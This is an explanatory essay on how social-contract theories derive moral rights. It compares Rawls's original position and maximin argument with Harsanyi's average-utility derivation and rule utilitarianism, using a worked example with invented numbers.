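# How social-contract theories derive moral rights, and how the result depends on who agrees and what they choose among

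## What it means to derive rights from a hypothetical agreement

Social-contract theorists in moral and political philosophy justify rules, institutions or rights by arguing that everyone who must live under them would agree to them in suitable conditions. The idea goes back at least to Protagoras and Epicurus. Thomas Hobbes gave it its modern form in *Leviathan* (1651), and John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant each reworked it. Philosophers then largely dropped it until John Rawls revived it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Contract theorists since Rawls have derived very different lists of rights. Some derive little more than protection against force and fraud, while others derive broad political liberties and a claim to a share of what a society produces. Much of the disagreement comes from how each theorist describes who takes part in the imagined agreement, what they know,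 and what they may choose.

### Moral rights and schedules of rights

A moral right is a claim on other people that does not depend on law. "Claim" is used here in the sense defined by the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. A child's claim against abuse, for example, puts a duty on every other person, whatever anyone has signed or promised. Hohfeld distinguished claims from privileges. A person has a privilege to do something when she has no duty not to do it. In Hobbes's "state of nature", the condition of people without government, everyone has an unlimited privilege of self-defence and nobody has a claim against attack, so a contract theorist who starts there has to explain where claims come from.

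A negative right, such as a right against assault, requires others only not to interfere, while a positive right, such as a right to welfare support, requires them to provide something. In his chapter for Frey's *Utility and Rights* (1984), Jan Narveson adds that other people may enforce rights, by anything from a look of disapproval to execution, and that this distinguishes rights from lesser moral demands.

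Narveson also holds that a person has a right when something about her gives others sufficient reason to acknowledge the matching duty. The stronger that reason is, the more real the right. The duty holds even for people who ignore it, so critics can accuse a government of violating rights it has never recognised.

Two theorists may both defend free speech and private property and still disagree about who holds these rights, how far they extend and which takes priority when they conflict. Comparing theories therefore requires comparing their whole schedules of rights, meaning the full list of rights each theory yields, with the holders, limits and priority of each. Narveson used the term more narrowly. His "rational schedule of rights" is a set of constraints on behaviour that all the relevant parties have reason to acknowledge, and whose enforcement is part of the bargain. For general human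 rights, the relevant parties are nearly everyone.

### Status, consequences and agreement

Philosophers usually justify rights in one of three ways. Status theorists start from what the right-holder is. Warren Quinn, for example, argued that a person's body and mind are parts of her, so it is fitting that she have the main say over what others do to them, whether or not this promotes general welfare. Rights justified this way are strong, perhaps too strong. Thomas Nagel, who defends the status view, concedes that some evils are great enough to justify torturing an innocent person to prevent them, and a theorist who began by setting consequences aside then has to explain why they count. Status theorists also struggle to explain the uneven limits of familiar rights, such as why people tolerate lies more in election campaigns than in advertising or in court. Instrumental theorists justify rights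 by their good consequences. John Stuart Mill thought that society should protect a person's rights because doing so produces the greatest total utility. This approach explains the uneven limits easily, maybe too easily, since a theorist with enough interests to appeal to can justify whatever right she already favoured. It also makes rights less secure. If framing an innocent man would prevent a major riot, a utilitarian has to explain why the best rules would forbid it. Contract theorists base rights on agreement, holding that a right exists because properly placed people would choose a principle that includes it when settling the basic terms of their dealings with one another.

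To argue for a particular right, a theorist then shows that the people making the agreement have strong reason to want it. Rawls defended a right to personal property by arguing that people need some material basis for independence and self-respect. T. M. Scanlon argued that reasonable people have reason to insist on basic rights because these give them protection and control over their own lives. This approach is attractive because requiring that each person have reason to accept the terms gives a minority some protection against being sacrificed for the majority's gain, without treating human inviolability as a brute fact. How much protection the minority gets depends on the details of the agreement.

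The three approaches overlap. The philosopher Rainer Forst bases one right, the right to justification, on status, and uses idealised demands for justification to derive the others. Some readers, including Eric Mack, think Scanlon's theory rests on natural rights that come before any contract.

### Why the agreement is hypothetical

Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau relied on consent in the everyday sense, an act by which a person binds herself. Locke held that only the consent of free men could make them members of a political society. Deriving rights from consent in this sense faces two problems. First, as David Hume argued in 1748, a person who can bind herself by consenting already has authority over herself, so consent presupposes at least one right and cannot be the source of every right. Second, the members of an existing society typically have not actually agreed to its arrangements.

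Since the mid-twentieth century, contract theorists have mostly asked a different question from their predecessors. The economist James Buchanan separated the question of what obliges a person to obey the law from the question of which institutions benefit everyone and last. Agreement serves as a kind of test for the second question. What rational people would agree to reflects the reasons they have, so a theorist can study the agreement to learn about those reasons. This works even if nobody has agreed to anything.

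The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* points out that the agreement in these theories is hypothetical in two ways. A theorist might ask whether citizens would accept a rule protecting freedom of worship if someone surveyed them, which a pollster could in principle find out. Most theorists also ask what the citizens would accept if they were better informed or less partial to their own position. No survey can answer that, because such citizens do not exist. Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement nobody made does not bind anyone. His objection has most force against theorists who claim that the agreement creates obligations, but the usual claim today is only that it indicates what reasons people have.

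### Contractarians and contractualists

Contract theorists disagree about whether the imagined parties may use moral ideas in reaching their agreement. Contractarians, in the narrow sense of the word, think they may not. They assume that the parties are self-interested and try to show that such parties would accept moral constraints anyway. Hobbes is the model for this approach, and David Gauthier is its best-known modern proponent.

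In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon describes morality as a compromise among people who would like to exploit others but fear being victims more, and he doubts that anyone with a ring of invisibility would keep to it. Moehler's *Contractarianism* starts from this challenge and traces the contractarian answer to Hobbes. Hobbes's people are roughly equal in that the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others. None of them can count on dominating the rest, so all have reason to want peace. The main reason for constructing parties without moral motives is that someone who doubts the whole of morality can still follow this argument, since it appeals only to her own aims.

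Contractualists, from Kant to Rawls and Scanlon, build moral ideas such as equality or justifiability into the parties or their situation. They assume that people owe each other some kind of equal respect and ask what exactly that respect requires. The moral ideas can be built into the situation rather than the parties' motives. Rawls's parties, for example, do not know who they are, and this ignorance, more than any generosity, stops them from favouring themselves.

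Contractarians object to contractualism on the grounds that people disagree about moral ideals but share a basic instrumental rationality, so an agreement that relies on rationality alone will hold even among knaves. Contractualists can answer that real people are often not knaves. Self-interested parties struggle to trust one another, and they may settle on burdensome second-best arrangements that more trusting people would find silly. Rules designed for knaves would then give real people poor guidance, and a contractualist might add that this remains true even when the knaves reason well.

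Moehler complains that writers have applied the labels inconsistently, and his own are easy to confuse, since he calls the whole family "contractarian moral theory" and the Hobbesian branch "moral contractarianism." He adds a third branch, moral conventionalism, which he traces to Hume. Conventionalists look at the rules that people have actually come to follow through repeated dealings. Because people have unequal influence on these conventions, a convention can leave everyone better off than having none and still serve some people much worse than an available alternative would.

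### The general model and what a theorist can vary

Despite these differences the theories share a structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as a general model. It has four terms:

- N, the parties: the imagined people who make the agreement.
- M, the setting in which they deliberate.
- R, the rules or principles they choose, which in a theory of rights means a schedule of rights.
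- N*, the addressees: the real people to whom the theorist wants to justify R.

In a social-contract model, hypothetical people choose rules under specified conditions. Their choice gives real people reason to accept and comply with those rules, to the extent that real people can share the hypothetical people's reasons for choosing them.

Deriving rights from a hypothetical agreement depends on two claims, either of which can be false. The first is that people of a certain description, in a certain setting, would choose a particular list of rights. The second is that their choice is relevant to the rights of real people. Suppose a theorist imagines perfectly informed and perfectly rational parties, and suppose that such parties would hold no religious beliefs. They would have no interest in religious freedom and might leave it off their list. The theorist's reasoning about their choice could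 be flawless and still be of no use to a society of imperfectly rational people who disagree about religion and need terms for living together. Yet the theorist cannot give the parties all the biases and false beliefs of real people, because the point of imagining the agreement was to reason better than real people do.

A theorist who fills in the model has at least five decisions to make, and each can change the schedule that comes out.

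A theorist has to say who the parties are, including whom they represent and how alike they are. Rawls gives his parties the same information and the same way of reasoning, so one party's choice stands in for everyone's. Gerald Gaus objects that this yields a single answer only by abstracting from the disagreements that made an agreement necessary. He argues that more realistic parties would prefer any of several contracts to none but would rank those contracts differently.

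She also has to settle what the parties know and want. They need beliefs about what life would be like with and without each schedule, and a standard for ranking the results. Rawls puts the parties behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know nothing about their own place in society, and has them rank outcomes by primary goods, his term for all-purpose means such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. Buchanan's "veil of uncertainty" removes less of this knowledge, and Gauthier lets people bargain knowing their own positions.

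The result also depends on the set of principles or schedules among which the parties choose. Hobbes gave them only two options, government or anarchy. Almost any government is better than anarchy, so the parties would agree to almost any government, including one that funds the arts. If they instead compared a government that funds the arts with one that does not, they might well disagree. Similarly, people who would all prefer some complete moral code to none may disagree about a particular right within it.

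The no-agreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail. For Hobbes it is the state of nature, for Rawls it is general egoism, and for other theorists it is the rules people already live under. The choice can matter a great deal where parties bargain, because someone who would do well without a deal can hold out for more. Rawls refused to build a theory of justice on bargaining because he did not think a person's power to threaten others was any basis for fairness.

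Last comes the rule for reaching agreement. If all the parties reason identically, unanimity comes free. Otherwise the theorist needs some way to get from different rankings to one result, and the options behave quite differently:

- Bargaining. In a simple version, two people each write down how much of a pot of money they want. If the demands fit within the pot, both get what they wrote; if not, both get nothing. Many divisions would satisfy this rule, so theorists add further conditions to single one out, and these are controversial.
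- Aggregation. The theorist combines everyone's rankings or benefits into one overall ranking. Kenneth Arrow's theorem on social choice casts doubt on any claim that one method of doing this is uniquely rational.
- Equilibrium. The theorist looks for an arrangement that nobody gains by leaving alone. In the "stag hunt", two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who goes after hare is safe whatever the other does. Both hunting stag is stable, and so is both hunting hare, which leaves open which of the two they will reach.

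Scanlon asks whether anyone has grounds to reject a principle, instead of whether everyone would agree to it. A principle fails if someone's objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to the alternatives.

### An example with invented numbers

The following example keeps a society fixed while changing the description of the agreement. The society has three groups of equal size, A, B and C, of which A is the strongest and C the weakest. Its members could adopt one of four schedules of rights or fail to agree on any. The table uses invented numbers to show the benefit to each member of a group.

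| Option | Rights it contains | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | No claims on anyone; people take and defend what they can | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Forced labour of C | A and B have protected rights and a claim to C's labour; C has no right against force | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Market without a minimum | Everyone has rights against force and rights to own and trade; nobody has a claim to support | 11 | 6 | 3 |
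| Market with a minimum | The same rights, plus a claim to a guaranteed minimum | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Highest minimum | The same rights, with the minimum as high as this society can sustain | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The parties choose among the four schedules, and the top row shows what each person gets if there is no agreement. In the second row, a member of A gets 12 from the forced labour of C and a member of B gets 10, while a member of C gets 0, one less than she would get with no agreement.

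Each unit in the table stands for the same amount of benefit to a member of A as to a member of C. Some theorists need that assumption, and others try to do without it. They also disagree about what the units should measure. Rawls would count primary goods, whereas the economist John Harsanyi would count utility, the degree to which people get what they prefer. A number cannot represent every objection a person might have to forced labour. A member of C could object to being compelled even if the work left her well fed, and a theorist who wants to count that objection has to consider it separately from the table.

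## Rawls: parties who do not know who they are

Rawls would ask someone to choose among the schedules in the table without knowing whether she belongs to A, B or C. In *A Theory of Justice* he called his version of the choice situation the original position. The parties in it choose principles for the "basic structure" of society, which includes the constitution, the legal system, the economy and the family. They choose once and cannot renegotiate. Rawls tried to make the conditions of the choice fair because he thought that whatever people agree to under fair conditions is fair.

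### What the parties know and want

The veil of ignorance has the largest effect on the result. Behind it, the parties do not know their class, race, gender, intelligence, wealth, religion or values, or whether they enjoy taking risks. They also know nothing about their society's history or how rich it is, but they do know general facts about economics, psychology, biology and politics.

A comparison with Locke, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* takes from Rawls's lectures, helps show what the veil contributes. Locke's people begin with equal political rights, but they know everything about themselves. Most of them, including all the women and the men without enough property, could rationally give up their political rights in return for the benefits of living under a government. The propertied men are in a strong enough position to insist on those terms.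 Nobody behind Rawls's veil can insist on terms that favour her own sex or class, because she doesn't know what they are. A party who might turn out to be a poor woman has strong reason to insist on an equal vote.

A thinner veil, like Harsanyi's, hides from each party only who she is, so she still has full knowledge of everyone's desires. Rawls thought this would let existing injustice influence the choice. If people in a segregated society have grown up with racial prejudice, a party who gives equal weight to everyone's desires gives weight to the prejudice too. His parties therefore know nothing about anyone's particular desires, including their own.

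Since the parties do not know what they want, Rawls has them rank principles by primary goods. Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, listed five kinds:

- the basic liberties, such as freedom of thought
- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation
- the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning features of institutions that give people confidence in their own worth and in their plans

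The parties prefer more of these goods to less. Rawls at first defended the list by saying that the goods are useful whatever a person plans to do with her life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, other philosophers answered by describing life plans for which one of the goods is useless. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty, for instance, has little use for wealth. Rawls later defended the list as what citizens need to develop and use two capacities, which he called the moral powers. The first, the capacity for a sense of justice, is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second, the capacity for a conception of the good, is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. In 1971 Rawls used the moral powers to explain why the parties count as equals. From 1980 onward he also gave the parties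 an interest in developing these powers, and this change affects the rights they choose.

Rawls also stipulates that the parties are mutually disinterested. Each one looks after the person she represents, as a trustee would, without envying the others or caring how they do. The people they represent may be as generous as anyone else. Because the parties do not envy each other, they will accept principles that permit an inequality if it raises their own share. Rawls also does not have to decide how much each party cares about the others compared with herself, since none of them is altruistic. Even without altruism, each party has to consider every position in society, because she might end up in any of them.

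Rawls also requires publicity, so everyone in the society will know which principles govern it. The parties therefore cannot choose a doctrine on the grounds that it would work better if only an enlightened few knew about it, as the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought might be true of utilitarianism. The principles must also be final, meaning that they override law, custom and self-interest, so someone who dislikes the result cannot appeal to a higher standard. They must rank conflicting claims, which counts against theories that offer several principles without an order of priority. They may not contain proper names, which excludes a rule that exempts one particular person.

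Last, the principles should be stable. People who grow up under them should come to support them out of a sense of justice, so that the principles don't depend on constant enforcement. A duty to care about billions of strangers as much as one's own children would fail this test, because most people would refuse to live by it. The choice of principles therefore depends partly on facts about human psychology.

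### The two principles and what they leave out

The parties choose from a short list of principles drawn from the history of philosophy, including several versions of utilitarianism, and Rawls argues that they would choose his own two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone can have together. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. Rawls called this last condition the difference principle.

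The basic liberties are a specific list:

- freedom of thought and liberty of conscience
- the political liberties, such as voting and holding office, and freedom of association
- the liberty and integrity of the person, which includes a right to hold personal property
- the rights and liberties that belong to the rule of law, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest

Rawls ranks his principles in "lexical" order, so that a later principle counts only once society has satisfied the earlier ones, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. The first principle comes before the second, and within the second, fair equality of opportunity comes before the difference principle. All of these come before efficiency and the sum of advantages. A government may therefore restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of basic liberty. Taylor, in *Rawls's Defense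 of the Priority of Liberty*, reads this as a ban on sacrificing the liberties for efficiency or for utilitarian or perfectionist ideals. For example, a government could not deny a group the vote because its members might block policies needed for economic growth, or run a discriminatory draft because it was the least disruptive way to raise an army. The ban holds even when the people who lose the liberty are the ones who benefit economically.

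The priority of liberty applies only under "reasonably favourable conditions", meaning that a society's institutions, culture and economy would let people exercise the liberties if the political will existed. Where a society cannot sustain the priority, Rawls applies a more general rule that it should distribute all the primary goods equally unless an unequal distribution helps the least favoured. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he also put a principle of basic needs ahead of the first principle, because people who lack basic necessities cannot understand or use their liberties.

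Rawls's two principles are rules for institutions, so they do not cover everything that one person can claim from another. He also has the parties agree to duties for individuals, including duties not to injure the innocent, to help others and to show them respect, along with an obligation to keep promises. A full Rawlsian list of rights would include the claims that match these duties.

The right to property on Rawls's list of liberties covers only personal property. The list does not include a right to own the means of production, such as factories and land, or unlimited freedom of contract. Rawls considered two wider property rights and rejected both. One would add private ownership of productive resources and some rights to acquire and bequeath property. The other would give everyone an equal right to take part in controlling productive resources, which society would own collectively.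 Rawls did not think either right was necessary for people to develop and exercise their moral powers, so the choice between them has to wait until people know more about their society's history and circumstances.

Members of A might object to paying for a guaranteed minimum because it interferes with their right to own and trade. If unlimited rights to own and contract were basic liberties, the priority of liberty would support their objection, and no benefit to C could outweigh it. Rawls leaves these rights off his list of basic liberties, so the difference principle can regulate ownership and trade in C's favour.

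### The maximin argument

Rawls argued that the parties would choose these principles over utilitarianism because they should follow the maximin rule, under which a person picks the option whose worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of any other. A person following this rule would design a society as if her enemy were going to assign her a place in it.

Rawls agreed that this is usually a bad way to make decisions. Suppose one lottery pays either nothing or 100, and another pays either 0.01 or 1. Maximin recommends the second lottery, which is absurd in most situations. It stops being absurd if the player will die without at least 0.01. Rawls thought the choice in the original position was closer to this unusual case, and he gave three conditions that make maximin reasonable:

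1. The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
2. She can live with the worst outcome of the maximin option, and cares relatively little about getting more than it guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that she could not accept.

The first condition attracted most of the early criticism. Harsanyi argued that a person with no information about the probabilities should treat every position as equally likely and maximise her expected benefit. But in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls said that the first condition plays only a minor role and that the second and third are crucial. On this later view, a party who had some idea of her chances of ending up rich or poor would still have reason to refuse to gamble, because she could lose the freedom to live by her own convictions.

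The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the role of primary goods to explain why the parties care so little about gains above the minimum. A party knows that income and liberties are means to whatever the person she represents ultimately cares about. She cannot assume that twice the income will make that person's life twice as good, but she can make sure that the person has enough to pursue those ends. This is a good reason to secure an adequate share, though it does not obviously show that the parties should keep raising the minimum once everyone has enough.

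Rawls denies that his parties are unusually afraid of risk, though critics often say he must have made them so. The parties do not know their attitudes to risk, and he compares their caution to that of ordinary people who insure their homes. Even someone who loves gambling would want protection against being born into a repressive society where she could never gamble.

In the example, the worst outcome is 0 under forced labour, 3 under the market without a minimum, 4 under the market with a minimum and 5 under the highest minimum. Parties who use maximin therefore choose the highest minimum.

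Rawls would have excluded forced labour before comparing these numbers. It violates the liberty of the person, and the priority of liberty means the gains to A and B cannot make up for this. If the members of C were so well fed and housed that their benefit rose from 0 to 6, forced labour would have the best worst outcome in the table, and maximin applied to the numbers alone would select it. Rawls would still reject it, because the members of C would lack a basic liberty.

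Without forced labour among the options, the case for using maximin is weaker. If a member of C can live decently on 4, the market with a minimum does not have an unacceptable worst outcome, so the third condition fails. Moving to the highest minimum would give each member of C one more unit but take three from each member of A and one from each member of B. Rawls did not think maximin was the rational rule once every option guaranteed the basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used the maximin argument mainly to support the first principle and fair equality of opportunity, and relied on other arguments for the difference principle.

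One of those other arguments starts from an equal division, which is a natural starting point because nothing distinguishes the parties from one another behind the veil. They would then agree to depart from it if paying productive people more left some people better off and nobody worse off. The difference principle and maximin both favour the highest minimum in the table, but a critic who refutes the maximin argument for that choice still has to answer this one.

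### Liberty of conscience and the strains of commitment

Rawls's strongest argument for the priority of liberty concerns religion. A party knows that the person she represents probably has religious, philosophical or moral convictions, but not what they are or whether most people share them. Suppose one of the available principles would let the majority restrict minority worship in exchange for some other benefit. The person she represents might gain from this as a member of the majority, but the restriction could stop a member of the minority from living by their beliefs. Rawls argues that a party who took this gamble would not be taking convictions seriously. So if any workable principle on the list guarantees equal liberty of conscience, she has to choose it.

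A party cannot safely take the gamble by assuming that she represents a nihilist, who has no convictions to protect. She cannot know this, and even a nihilist has reason to want protection from an intolerant religious majority.

Rawls admits that, strictly speaking, this is not an argument. He is pointing out what follows when people choose behind a veil and must protect their convictions without knowing what those convictions are. His point also depends on the claim that convictions are not something people trade for money or status. If someone insists that every human interest can be traded for money, so that some increase in income would always compensate for some loss of religious freedom, Rawls says the discussion has reached an impasse. The most he can do is show that the scheme of liberties as a whole fits the deepest convictions of a democratic society.

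In Rawls's argument from the "strains of commitment", the parties have to live with the agreement and may not enter it in bad faith, so each must believe that she could willingly comply with it whatever her position in society turned out to be. A utilitarian society might require the worst off to accept lower prospects so that people who already have more can have still more. Rawls thought very few people could accept this without resentment. A party who foresees that she could not keep such an agreement has reason not to make it.

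This argument also gives Rawls a reply to Jean Hampton and Gauthier, who objected that parties who all reason alike are not making a contract, since one person could make the choice alone. He can answer that some agreements involve a shared commitment without bargaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives marriage and the Mayflower Compact as examples. Each of Rawls's parties commits herself on the condition that the others do too, so she has to consider whether she could keep her commitment to them, which a person choosing alone would not have to do.

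A utilitarian can reply that people's willingness to sacrifice depends on their upbringing. For centuries people have accepted restraints on their interests for the sake of religion, and perhaps education could teach them to do the same for the general welfare. Rawls's argument therefore relies on the psychological claim that people become attached to institutions that look after their good and resent those that take advantage of them. The claim is plausible, but evidence about how people behave could count against it.

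Members of A also bear some strain. Under the highest minimum each of them gets 7, when she could have had 11 in a market without a minimum. Rawls would reply that she still has more than anyone else, and that the alternative would require people with less to give up something for people with more. That seems right about forced labour, but less clearly right about the choice between a decent minimum and the highest possible one, because the worst-off people would be secure either way.

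### Hart's objection and Rawls's reply

In a 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice* in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected, among other things, that Rawls had not explained why self-interested parties would rank liberty above everything else. The parties have reason to want liberty, but a party does not know whether the person she represents would rather have full political rights or a smaller say in government and a higher income. The priority rule would prevent people who want that trade from making it, but without the rule, others may impose the trade on someone who hates it. Which outcome is worse depends on what the person cares about, which the veil hides, so maximin does not settle the question. Hart suspected that Rawls was quietly relying on his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen who would never exchange political activity for material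 comfort.

Hart's other main objection concerned conflicts between liberties. Rules of order in a debate stop people from speaking whenever they like, but without them nobody can have much of a debate. The phrase "most extensive" suggests that we can compare amounts of liberty, such as those with and without rules of order, but Rawls had not explained how.

Rawls accepted that both objections exposed serious gaps in his book, and he replied in his 1981 lecture, which he expanded considerably for publication in 1982. He explained the priority of liberty with a fuller account of what the parties want for the people they represent. As before, they want to protect those people's existing convictions, but they also want to secure the conditions for developing and exercising the two moral powers.

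This gives the parties more reasons to protect liberty of conscience. People sometimes discover that their way of life is a mistake, and they cannot revise it unless they are free to question it and to make further mistakes. Some people also care about having examined their way of life for themselves, so for them examining it is part of a good life as well as a means to one. The parties have reason to protect freedom of association too, because a person who may not meet others who share her beliefs has little opportunity to practise them.

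The argument from the sense of justice is less direct. Rawls does not allow the parties to value justice for its own sake, since they are supposed to be choosing principles of justice on other grounds. They may value it only as a means to the good of the people they represent. Rawls argues that it is a useful means in three ways:

- A society whose members can rely on one another's sense of justice needs fewer harsh penalties to hold it together.
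- Equal basic liberties, publicly affirmed, support each citizen's self-respect.
- Citizens who cooperate on such terms can share in achievements that none of them could manage alone. Rawls compares them to musicians who could each have learned any instrument but can only produce the music of an orchestra together.

These interests give a party a strong reason to protect the liberties that the moral powers require, whatever else the person she represents wants. She no longer has to guess how that person would trade votes for income. Rawls says that the priority of liberty now rests on a liberal conception of the person and not "on considerations of rational interests alone". He thus largely accepts Hart's diagnosis, although his ideal differs from the one Hart suspected. Rawls presents it as a view of how citizens should regard one another in politics, and it leaves them free to find politics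 unimportant in their own lives.

Rawls changed the first principle to deal with conflicts between liberties. In the 1971 version, each person had a right to the most extensive system of equal basic liberties. Now each has a right to "a fully adequate scheme" of them. Each liberty has a central range that institutions must protect. A rule that people speak in turn regulates free speech without affecting its central range, whereas a ban on arguing for a particular religious or political doctrine restricts it. When liberties conflict, people can compare how important each one is to developing and exercising the moral powers. This comparison gives some guidance, but reasonable people will still disagree about whether to restrict hate speech, or whether the gain in equal political influence from limiting campaign donations outweighs the loss of free speech.

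Rawls also gave more prominence to the first principle's guarantee that the political liberties have roughly equal worth for everyone, which he thought he had left underdeveloped in 1971. He distinguished a liberty from its worth, meaning how useful it is to the person who has it. A rich citizen and a poor one may have the same freedom to travel even though only one can afford the fare. The difference principle tolerates some inequality of this kind, but the first principle requires that everyone have a fair chance to hold office and influence political decisions, regardless of wealth. Otherwise the rich could control legislation to their own advantage. Rawls thought preventing this would probably require keeping political parties independent of concentrated private wealth and having the public pay much of the cost of politics.

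Redescribing the parties therefore changed the rights they would choose, but Rawls said that the structure and content of his theory remained much the same. The familiar liberties all stayed on the list. The main change was to how far the right to liberty extends. Under the old wording, a person could claim an additional basic liberty simply because everyone could have it at once. Now she has to show that it belongs in an adequate scheme by connecting it to the moral powers. Neither private ownership of factories nor an equal right to help control them passes this test. Rawls wanted to keep the list short because each new liberty can conflict with the others and weaken their protection.

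The reply also affects how much of the theory rests on rational choice. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls described the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice. He later wrote in the *Restatement* that this was "simply a mistake", as Véronique Munoz-Dardé quotes in Revista IDEES. She thinks the original position is best understood as a way of organising reasons that people who care about justice already have. *Rational choice and the original position* (2015) defends Rawls's earlier claim. On that reading, a principle is justified because people of a certain kind would rationally choose it under certain conditions, and the choice of conditions is part of the justification.

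On either reading, someone who rejects Rawls's description of citizens can resist his conclusion. She might not want to revise her way of life, and might happily trade her vote for a higher income. Rawls can reply that citizens who regard one another as free and equal should not base their institutions on such trades, but he has not shown that she is being irrational.

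## Harsanyi: parties with an equal chance of being anyone

John Harsanyi (1920–2000) saw no mistake in a person's willingness to trade her vote for a higher income. He counted her preference at full strength, along with the preference of anyone who would hate the trade. He published his version of a choice behind a veil in 1953, four years before Rawls first published his. The two situations are nearly the same, but Harsanyi concluded that the parties in his would maximise the average utility of the members of society. Rights enter his theory later, as rules that help to maximise that average.

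### From an equal chance to average utility

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, distinguishes personal preferences from moral judgements. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a badly paid official expresses a personal preference. He makes a moral judgement if he compares the two systems as though he had an equal chance of occupying any position in each. He may know that he is a millionaire, but he must do his best to disregard it.

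Suppose a society has n members, and write U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ for the utility each of them would have under some schedule of rights. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. By the equal-chance assumption, a party has a probability of 1/n of being each member.
2. A rational person maximises her expected utility, which she finds by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.
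3. The expected utility of the schedule is therefore (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n, which is the average utility of the members.

So a party who cares only about how well she will do ranks schedules as an average utilitarian would. If the population size is fixed, ranking by total utility gives the same order.

If the invented numbers in the example measure utility, the averages are as follows.

| Schedule | A | B | C | Average |
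|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced labour of C | 12 | 10 | 0 | 7.33 |
| Market without a minimum | 11 | 6 | 3 | 6.67 |
| Market with a minimum | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7.00 |
| Highest minimum | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.00 |

Harsanyi's party chooses forced labour. She has a one in three chance of getting 0, but the two in three chance of getting 10 or more makes up for it. She ranks the option with the highest minimum, which maximin selects, last of the four.

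The second step requires measuring how much better one outcome is than another, as well as ranking them. Harsanyi used the measure that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, which economists estimate from people's choices among gambles. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, winning must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing $5. Rawls objected that these numbers reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that the risks someone will take for a thing are evidence of how much he wants it. Someone who risked his life escaping from a government that barred him from university probably wants an education very badly, and Harsanyi saw nothing wrong with giving that desire a high priority.

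Even if he is right about this, we can use the numbers to compare gains and losses only within one person's life. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that multiplying all of a person's numbers by the same positive amount leaves every choice they represent unchanged. If we triple C's numbers in the table to 0, 9, 12 and 15, they describe C's preferences as well as before, but the market with a minimum now has the highest average, 9.67, while forced labour still has 7.33. The derivation therefore depends on a common scale for different people's utility.

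Harsanyi thought people find this scale by imaginative empathy. I imagine having another person's position, tastes, upbringing and temperament, and ask how satisfied I would then be. Someone who dislikes fish has to imagine liking it before she can judge what a fish dinner is worth to a person who loves it. The method assumes that people's psychological reactions are much the same once we have allowed for such differences. Harsanyi admitted that no observation can verify this, but pointed out that we rely on a similar assumption when we believe that other people have feelings at all. He also noted that we cannot avoid these comparisons, as when a family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most. These are good reasons for making rough comparisons, but they offer less support for a choice that depends on the difference between 7.33 and 7.00.

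Harsanyi's second argument does not use the veil. It assumes that each individual's preferences, and the moral preferences of the person judging, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that if somebody prefers one option and nobody prefers the other, the first is morally better. These assumptions imply that options must be ranked morally by a weighted sum of individual utilities, and a further axiom of equal treatment makes the weights equal. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that this shows nothing about well-being, because the utilities in the theorem represent preferences over gambles, whereas a utilitarian needs to add up how well people's lives go. The objection also applies to the veil argument. Greaves defends Harsanyi against it in *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*.

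### Rights as rules that maximise utility

Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian, so he did not want people to calculate average utility every time they act. He held that an act is right if it conforms to the correct moral rule for that kind of situation, and that the correct rule is the one that would maximise social utility if everyone followed it. An act utilitarian, by contrast, judges each act directly by its effect on utility.

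The difference matters when people have to coordinate. In one of Harsanyi's examples, 1,000 voters strongly favour a measure and 800 will vote against it. If the supporters are act utilitarians who find voting slightly inconvenient, each will vote only if she expects her vote to be decisive. A decisive vote is very unlikely, so most stay at home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians choose between a rule that they all vote and a rule that none of them do, so they all vote and the measure passes.

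Harsanyi thought the effect of rules on expectations was more important. An act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever breaking it would do even slightly more good. If everyone knew that people treated promises this way, nobody could rely on them, and people would stop working in return for a promise of later payment. A rule utilitarian weighs this loss against the good each proposed exception would do, and so allows few exceptions. Harsanyi defended rights in the same way. People plan, work and cooperate better when they know that others will not override their rights for some immediate benefit, so the best rules forbid this except in rare emergencies.

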